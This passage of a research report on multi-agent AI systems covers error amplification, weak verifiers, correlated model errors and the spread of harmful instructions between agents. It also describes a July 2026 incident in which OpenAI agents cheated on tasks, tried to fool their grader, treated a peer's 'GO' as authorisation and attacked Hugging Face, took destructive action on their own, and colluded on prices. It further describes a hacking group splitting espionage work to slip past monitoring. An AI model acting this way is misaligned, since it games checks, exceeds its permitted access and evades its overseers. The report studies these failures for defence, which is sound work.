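The other uses the trace, the record of what the agents wrote and did, to estimate how much extra work arises when coordination between the agents breaks down. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are of this second kind. In the grid, the third column follows from the average success rates in the second column.

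| Architecture | Tasks solved | Task-level amplification | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

The 17.2 figure can't be a ratio of wrong results, because a single agent failed 53.4 percent of the tasks and even a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.9 times as often. In a January 2026 blog post on an earlier version, Kim and colleagues described the figure as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, which makes it easy to misread as such a ratio. An assessor who multiplied an expected loss by 17.2 would greatly overstate the risk.

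The 17.2 figure also has little bearing on meshes, because it comes from independent teams, whose agents never talk to each other. The closest thing to a mesh in the study is the decentralized team, with a figure of 7.8, which consisted of three agents under one owner debating for three rounds.

It isn't clear that error amplification explains much about which teams succeed. When Kim and colleagues included it in a statistical model alongside other measures, such as coordination overhead, it had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.658). But each architecture has a single amplification figure for all six benchmarks, so the model could hardly separate its effect from those of other differences between the architectures.

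The model's overall fit is modest, explaining about 37 percent of the variation in success among configurations it hasn't seen (cross-validated R² of 0.373). An earlier version, with 180 configurations, had an R² of 0.513. The model is better at ranking architectures, and identifies the best one for 87 percent of held-out configurations. But when the researchers tested it on web browsing with three newer AI models, it predicted each time that the hybrid team would do best, when in fact a centralized or decentralized team did.

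### Teams without an orchestrator

Decentralized teams solved slightly more tasks overall than centralized ones, but which type did better depended on the task. In web browsing, decentralized teams did 9.2 percent better than a single agent, and centralized teams did 0.2 percent better. In financial analysis, centralized teams did 80.8 percent better than a single agent, and decentralized teams did 74.5 percent better.

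Every kind of team did worse than a single agent at the Minecraft tasks, which require steps in a strict order. The single agent succeeded 56.8 percent of the time, decentralized teams 33.2 percent, centralized teams 28.2 percent and independent teams 17.0 percent. To make a stone wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the ingredients into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team sent one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although neither job needed a separate agent. The team used its budget on messages, and the orchestrator's checks couldn't make up for that.

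The debating agents also caught many of the errors that an orchestrator would have caught. Kim and colleagues reported logical contradiction rates of 9.1 percent in centralized teams, 11.5 percent in decentralized teams and 16.8 percent in independent ones. The rates of lost context, such as forgetting a fact that an agent had already established, were 8.3, 11.2 and 24.1 percent. Adding peer checking reduced both rates more than replacing peer checking with an orchestrator did.

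In web browsing tests that paired a strong and a weak model from the same company, teams did better when the weak model was the orchestrator and the strong one did the work. This held for all three companies tested. An orchestrator also assigns tasks, so this isn't a pure test of checking, but it suggests that better checking doesn't make up for weaker workers.

### Planting a fault

The mistakes in these experiments arose without intervention, but other researchers introduce a fault deliberately and measure the damage. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that tested the drones, put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems. Without warning the other agents, they either rewrote the faulty agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or altered its messages before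 they reached the others.

Huang and colleagues found that performance fell by 5.5 percent in systems with a higher-level agent, 10.5 percent in flat systems and 23.7 percent in systems where each agent passes its work down a line. They attribute the smaller drop to the higher-level agent, which sees several agents' answers to the same question and can compare them, and they therefore recommend hierarchies.

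That recommendation goes further than the evidence. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now very old. There were only two systems of each type, and they also differed in their prompts and number of agents. One of the "flat" systems had only two agents. Most importantly, the main experiments always put the fault in a worker, such as a programmer or a debater, and never in the agent that gave the final verdict. The damage was greater when the researchers corrupted an agent that hands out tasks. One system scored 25.3 on programming with a corrupted instructor and 29.3 with a corrupted assistant. Another scored 22.0 with a corrupted product manager and 26.8 with a corrupted programmer.

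A central position doesn't make an agent a checker, either. In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) linked six agents in various patterns and had one of them spread misinformation. The agents judged whether factual statements were true, and in each round every agent read its neighbours' answers and revised its own. No agent in the star, the pattern with a central agent, was assigned to verify anything. After ten rounds, the honest agents' accuracy had dropped furthest in the star, from 95.0 to 66.8 percent. It fell from 94.1 to 80.4 percent when every agent was linked to every other, and from 93.5 to 84.2 percent in a chain.

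The chain was the safest pattern in Yu and colleagues' experiments but the most fragile in those by Huang and colleagues. This is probably because each agent in Yu and colleagues' chain had its own answer to the question, while a tester at the end of a programming line has only the code it receives. The ranking of patterns also varies by task. On maths problems, the fully linked group did best, but it scored less than three points above the worst pattern.

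### Lost and damaged messages

A check can also fail because the evidence never reaches it. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents in more than 29,000 runs by blocking some of the messages between them and removing or corrupting parts of others. Flat teams still completed 53.0 percent of their tasks, compared with 3.3 percent for teams in a sequence and 3.2 percent for hierarchies.

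Almost all of this gap came from one step, where an agent passes its evidence to the agent that verifies it or makes the decision. When the researchers blocked that message, flat teams succeeded about 66.5 percentage points more often than the other two. When they interfered with earlier steps, the difference was under 0.7 points. Flat teams usually had another route for the evidence. Switching a failed team to a flat structure fixed between 19 and 27 percent of the failures, while switching its model fixed less than 5 percent.

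Hierarchies ranked first in one set of experiments and last in another. These results are consistent if protection comes from having several sources, and a hierarchy helps only when it provides them. A debate judge can compare at least two answers to the same question, whereas a verifier that depends on a single message has nothing to compare it with.

An agent may not detect that part of a message is missing. Zhou and colleagues found that 20.7 percent of failures gave no immediate sign, and that this rose to 76.2 percent when only part of a message was lost. An agent reading ordinary sentences can accept an incomplete message and carry on, whereas a conventional program would usually reject a message with missing fields.

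### Checks that miss errors

Many systems already have a verifier, but it is often weak. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 records of agents at work in seven software frameworks. They sorted the failures into 14 types under three headings: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and failures of verification. Verification failures made up a little under a quarter of the total. Of all failures, 9.1 percent involved an incorrect check, 8.2 percent a missing or incomplete one, and 6.2 percent a team that stopped too early.

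Cemri and colleagues found that verifiers help but often check only superficial things. For example, a verifier can confirm that a program compiles but miss that it calculates the wrong total. Adding a higher-level check improved results by 15.6 percent in one of their trials. But more than three quarters of the failures fell under the other two headings, so a better verifier would often correct problems that a better design could have prevented.

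Checkers are also easy to mislead. Huang and colleagues took code that their agents had recognised as faulty and added a comment saying the bug was fixed. The agents in all six systems then accepted the code. One system was much less vulnerable to syntax errors because it ran the code through a compiler, which ignores comments. The grader in Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a similar advantage because a computer can check a formal proof step by step, but few business decisions can be checked this way.

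Agents can also be poor at checking each other's work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that estimated probabilities together. In one case, the majority's criticism during debate made the group abandon a correct minority view. In another, agents working in sequence produced a confident but baseless estimate without checking whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance.

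Monitoring how the agents communicate might reveal some errors before the agents finish. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) provides a newer catalogue of failures for early detection. It draws only on discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same warning signs appear in discussions that reach a correct one. An assessor would need that figure to estimate the number of false alarms.

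### Checking by every receiver

Agents can check the work they receive without a central checker. Huang and colleagues compared this approach with central checking in a three-agent programming line that scored 76.2 without faults. In the Challenger version, each agent's instructions let it dispute what other agents send it. In the other version, an added agent, the Inspector, reads every message and corrects any errors before passing it on.

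When the programmer agent was rewritten to be faulty, the score fell to 43.3. The Challenger raised it to 70.7, the Inspector to 74.4, and both together to 75.0. When messages were altered instead, the score fell to 40.9, and the Challenger did better than the Inspector, raising it to 72.0 compared with 67.7. The Challenger recovered more than 80 percent of the lost performance in both cases, which is encouraging for a mesh because each owner can give its own agent such instructions without anyone's permission.

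### A worked example with four agents

Suppose four agents handle a company's purchases. The first reads a supplier's quotation, the second writes the order, the third books the delivery and the fourth issues the payment. Each introduces an error 5 percent of the time, and an error anywhere makes the result wrong. With no checking, the share of wrong results is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5 percent.

If a final checker catches and corrects 80 percent of these, 0.2 × 18.5 ≈ 3.7 percent remain.

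Now remove the checker and let each agent catch 30 percent of the errors that reach it. The error rate after each agent is

new rate = 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.7 × previous rate).

The error rate rises from 5.0 percent after the first agent to 8.3, 10.5 and finally 12.0 percent. This last rate is lower than with no checking but more than three times as high as with the final checker.

Part of the difference comes from where the checks happen. No agent checks the fourth agent's work, so its errors always get through. If every receiving agent caught 80 percent of errors, as the final checker does, 6.2 percent of results would still be wrong. If they caught every error, 5 percent would still be wrong.

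The final checker has to be reasonably good to justify relying on it alone. If it catches only 35 percent of errors, it does no better than the four agents checking each other at 30 percent. A superficial verifier like those Cemri and colleagues describe could easily catch fewer.

The company could use both methods. If the final checker still caught 80 percent of the errors that the agents missed, 2.4 percent of results would be wrong. That figure is probably too low, since those errors are likely to be hard to catch, and agents built on the same model may overlook the same things. The example also leaves out false alarms. A checker that rejects one good order in ten could cost the company more than the errors it prevents.

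### When the checker itself goes wrong

A central checker can be the source of the error. In the false-news test, the summary agent overruled a correct majority in four runs out of ten. An attacker who controls the checker can do worse. Suppose a corrupted checker spoils every result, and that a share *c* of all results pass through it while it is corrupted. The total share of wrong results is then

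*c* + (1 − *c*) × 3.7 percent.

This equals the 12.0 percent for the system without a checker when *c* is about 8.6 percent. If purchases arrive evenly through the year, an attacker who controlled the checker for 32 days would cancel the checker's advantage.

This threshold slightly understates the checker's value because it leaves out attacks on the other four agents. Suppose instead that an attacker corrupts one of the five components at random, and that the corrupted component gets everything wrong. In the system with a final checker, a corrupted worker leads to 20 percent wrong results and a corrupted checker to 100 percent, for an average of 36 percent. Without the checker, the error rate depends on how many agents come after the corrupted one. It ranges from 40 percent for the first agent to 100 percent for the last, and averages 66 percent. The central checker is therefore still the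 better choice against random faults.

Attackers choose their targets deliberately, though. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) studied groups of agents trying to settle on a shared convention, and found that attacks took the least effort when they targeted the hubs, the agents with the most links. In the purchasing example, an attacker who can choose any agent could spoil all the results in either system, by taking over the checker in one or the fourth agent in the other. But if the company grows to run 50 such chains with one shared checker, that checker can spoil the results of all 50, whereas the last agent of one chain can spoil only that chain's results.

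A hub is safer than peer checking when it sees several versions of the work or can test the work itself, can stop a bad result, and is at least as hard to corrupt as the agents it checks. It is the weak point when its evidence comes through a single route, when it passes on information without verifying it, or when so many agents depend on it that an attacker would target it first. An assessor therefore needs to know what the hub receives and who can change its instructions.

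In a mesh, nobody can make every agent use one checker. The purchasing company can still use one to check its own payments before they go to the bank, which gives it a chance to catch the fourth agent's mistakes. It can't do the same for the supplier's agents, so if one ships the wrong goods, the company can't catch the error until the delivery arrives.

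## Whether agents fail independently of one another

A company without a reliable checker can give the same job to several agents and take the majority's answer. This reduces risk only if the agents fail independently.

Suppose five agents each judge whether an invoice is genuine, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. The majority is wrong when at least three agents are. If they fail independently, the chance of this is

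10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86 percent.

Now suppose half of each agent's errors have a shared cause, such as a style of forgery that their underlying model can't recognise. Then 5 percent of invoices fool all five agents at once. Each agent also makes its own errors on about 5.3 percent of the rest, which keeps its total at 10 percent. Those separate errors produce a wrong majority only 0.13 percent of the time, so the overall rate is

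5 + 0.95 × 0.13 ≈ 5.1 percent.

The vote is now six times as likely to be wrong, although each agent is as accurate as before. Adding agents would hardly reduce this kind of error, which engineers call common-cause failure, because even a thousand agents would all be wrong about the same 5 percent of cases.

Checking has the same weakness as voting. In the first invoice example, a checking agent that missed one false account in ten cut the expected loss from $6,000 a month to $600. The $600 figure is right only if the checker also misses one in ten of the forgeries that have already fooled the reading agent. If both agents use the same model and the checker misses half of those forgeries, the expected loss is $3,000 a month.

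A shared cause can also make the worst case much worse without changing the average loss. Say 100 companies each use an agent with a 1 percent chance per month of a $10,000 error. The expected total loss is $10,000 a month whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the chance that more than five companies have one in the same month is about 0.05 percent. If they all come from one fault in a shared model, the companies together lose $1 million in one month out of a hundred, on average. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves that a standard class of risk measures counts such a shared shock in full, however many agents there are. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reaches a similar result for trading agents, whose shared errors can also build up over time because each trade changes the market they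 all respond to.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In a set of 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, they picked the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. This matters for voting because wrong answers do more harm when they agree than when they are split across several options.

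Models from the same company made more similar errors. More surprisingly, so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Part of this similarity could come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models would be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. But that is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because a similar one appeared when the researchers compared 20 models' ratings of job applicants with human ratings.

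*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) turns the correlation into an effective number of forecasters. If *n* agents' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the agents are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten agents using the same model had a correlation of 0.68, so they were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. At that correlation, no number of agents would be worth more than 1/ρ, or about 1.5. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for one agent alone. The margin of error is too wide to show that the group was worse, but it clearly gained little from having ten members.

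### Agents that make the same choice

Agents can also behave alike when there is no right answer. When Anthropic started 30 copies of a model at the same time on its game-building task, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group was asked to create something impressive, over half built one of two types of program. The agents in this group could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

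Agents may cause harm when they all adopt the same plan for using a scarce resource. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. Asking more often is sensible for one agent if the others don't do it. In a repeated game where agents could cooperate or betray each other, they also all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which reduced everyone's rewards.

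Anthropic expects agents to vary more outside the laboratory, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

### Conformity and collusion

Agents with different starting points can still converge on the same mistake by following one another. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm (2026)* describes a line of agents choosing between candidates. After the researchers added one seemingly objective sentence, the first agent strongly favoured the youngest candidate, and the later agents treated its reasoning as confirmation. Their agreement therefore added little evidence beyond the first agent's opinion.

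Huang, Jiang and colleagues, who ran the false-news test, also found that repeated rounds of discussion could win over a moderator who initially disagreed with the majority. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, some OpenAI agents cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue.

One precaution is to have every agent commit to an answer before it reads the others'. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents make judgments such as whether someone earned more than $50,000, and replaced some agents' answers with openly sexist ones. In groups where all agents could read each other's answers, the replacement had less effect on an agent's next answer if that agent had already made its own decision.

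Sometimes agents have a reason to act alike. In Anthropic's pricing game, agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". Agents also matched prices through public listings when they had no direct channel. This is more ambiguous, because fierce competition would also bring sellers with equal costs to the same price, close to cost. Anthropic classes the matching as collusion, and Huang, Jiang and colleagues also saw sellers keep prices high without an explicit channel.

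Blocking private messages is a weak control against collusion, since sellers have to publish their prices and can coordinate through them. Instructions to the agents are unreliable as well. Huang, Jiang and colleagues told agents to avoid collusion or behave fairly, and found that they might still settle on exploitative strategies if these were profitable and nothing in the environment enforced the rule. Enforcement could mean auditing prices or designing the market so that collusion isn't profitable, but somebody needs the authority to do it.

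### When a bad instruction keeps spreading

A failure can also start in one agent and spread to others. In an early study, Lee and Tiwari (2024) examined harmful instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent like a computer virus. The simplest epidemic models show when such an instruction will spread.

Suppose each affected agent passes a bad instruction or belief to *k* others, and each of these adopts it with probability *p*. One affected agent then leads to *kp* more on average. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of collective behaviour across several sciences, calls this figure the reproduction number and gives 1 as the tipping point. With *k* = 8 and *p* = 0.2,

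*kp* = 8 × 0.2 = 1.6,

so the instruction spreads. After ten steps, each new generation has about 110 affected agents for every one at the start. This assumes that agents keep meeting others who haven't seen the instruction, so it describes the early stage and not how far the spread will go.

If screening blocks a share *s* of the harmful messages, the reproduction number falls to (1 − *s*) × 1.6. It reaches 1 when

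*s* = 1 − 1/1.6 = 37.5 percent.

Blocking 37.5 percent of harmful messages stops the spread from growing, and blocking more makes it die out. To block that share, a filter that recognises 60 percent of harmful messages would have to protect 62.5 percent of the agents, because 0.6 × 62.5 = 37.5. One company could install the filter on all its agents, but in a mesh, enough owners would have to choose to install it.

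The average number of links can badly underestimate the danger if some agents have far more links than others. In a network of 100 agents where 90 have four links each and ten hubs have 44 each, the average is still eight, but each hub is more likely than other agents to receive a message and can pass it to 44 agents. *Emergence* relates the threshold for *p* to the average number of links divided by the average of the squared number of links. This ratio is 8/64 = 12.5 percent if every agent has eight links, but 8/208 ≈ 3.8 percent in the network with hubs.

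At *p* = 0.2, screening messages at random in that network would have to block about 81 percent of the harmful ones. But if only the ten hubs screened messages, and they blocked every harmful one, the other 90 agents would have at most four links each, and *kp* would be no more than 0.8. Filtering therefore takes the least effort at the hubs, which are also an attacker's best targets.

### Measured spread between agents

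How serious this is depends largely on *p*, which Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to measure in *Mind Viruses*. They used an automated search to produce messages that urge an agent to adopt an idea or take an action, and then to pass the message on. Agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history between meetings, so a message survived only if an agent saved it to a file.

Some messages asked for an action, such as creating an advertisement for a cryptocurrency. Agents that saved such a message in their standing instructions passed it on successfully 55 percent of the time. Agents that saved it elsewhere succeeded 17 percent of the time, and most of the failures occurred because they forgot or ignored the message. At those rates, each agent in the first group would need to meet two others for the message to spread, and each agent in the second would need to meet six.

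These rates are close to a worst case, because the researchers had tuned the messages to the models and most of the agents had nothing else to do. Giving agents a task reduced the spread by distracting them. Agents with a short warning in their instructions were almost totally immune, and they often persuaded affected agents to delete the message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass the messages on, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

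The same search failed to produce a message that spread through posts alone on a local copy of Moltbook. On the real site, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts, none very successful. They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agrees that the spread they studied is easy to mitigate at present, but suggests that the result may partly reflect the difficulty of simulating realistic spread.

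Newer work is less reassuring. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants that were linked only by the documents their users exchanged. In the larger simulations, using GPT-5.6 Luna, an attack reached 60 to 80 percent of the assistants and passed through as many as eight in succession. The main version of the attack relied on the assistants sending documents to an outside service that the attacker controlled. Strict limits on outgoing connections would block this version, but a personal assistant needs some outside connections to be useful.

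Filtering is harder when a message contains nothing obviously harmful. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) searched for three-digit numbers that shift a model's preferences when it is instructed to love them. Telling one model to love 613 made it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. They gave such a number to the first of six agents in a line, each of which passed a message to the next. They discarded the few runs in which any agent mentioned the animal.

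Compared with random numbers, the chosen numbers made the first agent about 20 times as likely to name the lion, and the last agent about twice as likely. The effect on the last agent was still significant for only three of the ten animals. Numbers chosen to make agents more or less truthful had a much smaller effect, changing the first agent's accuracy by 1.0 percentage point and the third's by 0.4. The models were small ones from 2024, so this demonstrates a way that influence could spread between agents more than a present danger. Still, someone reading the messages would have seen only agents expressing enthusiasm for a number.

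Filters can miss a biased argument's influence when agents say they reject the argument. Chataigner and colleagues found that some agents explicitly rejected a sexist argument they had received but still reversed their decisions, deciding that evidence of a woman's income, which they had previously accepted, was insufficient.

Many agents can also pick up the same problem directly from something they all use. Anderson's examples are a laboratory's shared code and a very widely used website. This can look like contagion, but screening the agents' messages would not stop it because no agent needs to pass anything on.

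### Shared models or decentralization

Much of this correlation has little to do with decentralization. The models that Kim, Garg and colleagues compared answered their questions separately, and the agents that chose the same branch name had the same owner. Adding a hub doesn't fix a shared weakness if the hub has it too. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to judge others, it overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. Anderson recommends that a monitor use a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from another family.

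The flooded job queue is due more to a lack of coordination. Whoever runs the queue could limit each agent's requests without owning any of the agents. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but notes that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and the underlying model.

Links between agents can slow the spread of an error or speed it up. Chataigner and colleagues tested groups of five agents that all used the same model, so differences between the groups came from how the agents were linked. In a star arrangement using Qwen3-8B, one of the more susceptible models, replacing the central agent's first answer changed about 27 percent of the outer agents' decisions. Replacing the answers of one to three outer agents had almost no effect on the central agent's final decision. When all five agents could read each other's answers, their decisions changed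 little unless the researchers replaced four of the five answers. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' team of six coding agents, however, messages spread further when the first affected agent could contact all the others than when it could contact only one.

These results probably differ because different things were spreading. In the first experiment, every agent had the full details of the case and could judge it independently, so extra links brought in more honest opinions to counter the biased one. An instruction to copy a message can spread once a single agent accepts it, and extra links create more chances for that to happen. An assessor could reasonably want many links among agents that judge evidence and few among agents that act on instructions.

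Agents with different owners can still fail together. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. With random rankings, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent. Some of the agreement was legitimate, since every firm had the same job description and some applicants would have suited it badly. But an applicant whom the models misjudge has fewer second chances than if the 20 firms had judged independently.

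A mesh could still be more varied than one laboratory's team of identical agents, because its owners may choose different models and their agents will have different instructions and histories. But nobody can require this variety, or tell every owner to add a warning when a harmful message appears.

### What different models buy

Using different models makes agents' errors less correlated, but by less than the number of models suggests. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, the error correlation was 0.40 between agents with different models and 0.68 between agents with the same model. Ten agents with different models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters, compared with about 1.4 for ten with the same model.

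*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that groups of 16 identical agents got about 65 percent of answers right, and that no smaller group did noticeably better. According to the paper's abstract, two diverse agents can match or exceed 16 identical ones. Diverse agents can differ in their prompts or tools as well as their models. A company that runs a large group of identical agents might therefore gain more by replacing one with a different agent than by adding ten more identical ones.

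Programs written separately to the same specification often fail on the same inputs, as Knight and Leveson showed in the 1980s. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs that coding agents wrote using 23 models and three programming languages. Diversity reduced the shared failures, but the programs' failures were still far from independent.

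A vote among different models can even do worse than one good model. On questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the vote couldn't identify which one. The comparison slightly favors the single model, because a company would have to know in advance which model is best.

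Using different models can also limit contagion. In Weckbecker and colleagues' experiment, the link between a number and an animal was specific to each model, so a different model in the line might repeat the number without acquiring the preference. Suppose one model always adopts a certain harmful message and every other model ignores it. If that model runs a fifth of the agents and each agent contacts eight others at random, *kp* is still 1.6, but the message can never affect more than a fifth of the agents. But a group that used only Sonnet 4.6, which was resistant to the messages in Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests, would be safer from those messages than a mixture that included weaker models.

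Using different models does not protect against bad evidence that every agent reads. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that different models can fail together if they use the same corrupted search index or faulty tool. For example, five models that look up a supplier's bank account in the same altered database will all approve the wrong account. Agents can also create shared risk by reacting to one another. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* proves that herding can leave a risk that remains however many agents there are, even when every agent runs a different model and suffers independent shocks.

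Counting suppliers is a poor way to measure diversity. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that an audit has to compare how the models behave. The simplest comparison is to give two agents the same 1,000 cases and count how often both are wrong. If each is wrong on 100 and they fail independently, both will be wrong on about 10. If both are wrong on 60, the second agent can catch at most 40 percent of the first one's errors, even if the agents' models come from different companies.

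## Whether anyone can see the whole system and stop it

When many agents fail for the same reason, the damage depends on how soon someone notices and stops them. Current oversight assumes that someone can see what all the agents are doing and can halt every one of them. Managing both eventually isn't enough, because the overseer needs

time to notice + time to decide + time to halt < time until serious harm.

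Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to monitor it and to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. A company whose agent deals with another company's agent can therefore comply fully while holding only its own part of the record of their interaction.

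Developers rely on a similar assumption when they monitor agents one run at a time. In July 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that reviews everything an agent has done in a long session, not just its latest action, and can pause the session and alert the user. This helps catch an agent that drifts from its instructions, but it can miss a harmful job that someone has divided among many sessions. Anderson cites GTG-1002, a hacking group that used Anthropic's Claude for espionage. The group had Claude split the work into harmless-looking pieces for different sub-agents, and Anthropic's monitoring did not detect that the pieces together formed an espionage operation.

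### A joint record, enough reviewers and a switch

To see what happened in a mesh, an investigator has to combine logs that different owners keep. Suppose a buyer's log has its agent sending an order at 10:02:05, and the seller's log has the order arriving at 10:01:58. An order can't arrive before the buyer sends it, so the two clocks differ by at least seven seconds. Messages like this help the investigator put the events in the two logs in order. If two agents affected each other only through a public price list, the investigator has no messages between them to compare.

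Gaps also matter more as the chain of events gets longer. If ten events led to a loss and the investigator has a 90 percent chance of finding a record of each, the chance of finding all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent.

Someone has to read the record of the agents' actions or approve the actions as they happen. A reviewer who needs two minutes for each request can handle 30 an hour. If 100 agents each make six requests an hour, 20 reviewers are needed. In a mesh, each reviewer also sees only one side of a deal and may have no way to check what the other company's agent claims.

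A shutdown switch has to reach every agent that matters and leave things in a safe state. Say a company halts its purchasing agent after it has ordered the same goods twice but before it cancels the second order. The supplier's agent, which the company can't halt, ships both orders, so halting the purchasing agent has made the outcome worse.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of agents escaping their owner's oversight is the attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators represented METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave METR free use of its models but did not pay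 it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where noted.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each was meant to work alone, without internet access, but about 1,200 found a message board that one of them had set up. Between July 8 and July 13, they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack.

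Most of the agents' trouble began with tasks they couldn't do. OpenAI found that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon got the answers by cheating. But they believed the automated grader would also check how they had found the answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check.

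Wijk and colleagues identified 533 active agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started. Over 90 percent of them quickly joined the attack, though some may have done so only briefly. These agents account for about 500 of the 700 attackers, so roughly 200 must have been newer arrivals.

The 90 percent figure is alarming, but it describes agents that mostly found the board because they were already looking for ways to cheat. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the fewest that "tens of thousands" allows, the attackers were 3.5 percent of the total. Most of the others never saw the board, so nobody knows what they would have done if they had.

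### Coordinators that nobody appointed

OpenAI gave these agents no orchestrator, but several agents became orchestrators. The most active had the same task as the agent that had started the board. It sent roughly 20 percent of all assignments on July 9, 5 percent by July 11, and about 10 percent over its active periods. The agents it chose often passed on part of the work. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator.

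Some agents acted as recruiters. They looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruited agents' own tasks but give the others useful information. An assessor who examined only OpenAI's design for the test would have found no sign of this division of labour.

The coordinators had influence but no binding authority, so in the terms used here, the group had orchestrators but no arbiter among the agents. Agents used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other. When one coordinator asked everyone to hold while it prepared to copy private data, others waited. At another point, an agent ignored requests to pause and blocked its peers' work.

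It isn't clear whether stopping the coordinators would have stopped the attack. Early on July 12, all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified stopped running, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. But a large share of the other agents stopped at the same time, for reasons the investigators don't know, and the attack had produced little of use to the agents. The first coordinator's falling share of assignments also suggests that others could take over its role.

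Agents sometimes accepted permission from one another instead of from a person. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system but paused because nobody had asked it to attack an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and went ahead. Requiring agents to wait for approval is of little use if they don't check who gives it.

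Some agents left the board after judging the attack unethical, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. This is mildly encouraging, but an overseer would also want to know about agents destroying things on their own initiative.

### Reconstructing what happened

Wijk and colleagues had much better access than anyone investigating a mesh could expect. OpenAI gave them a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning. The researchers traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, so they could work out how an idea had passed through the group.

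The record had gaps. The transcripts didn't include the time of each action, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI retrieved. To find out how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the action that had written each. They concluded that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Agents had also exchanged some information elsewhere, including through outside services.

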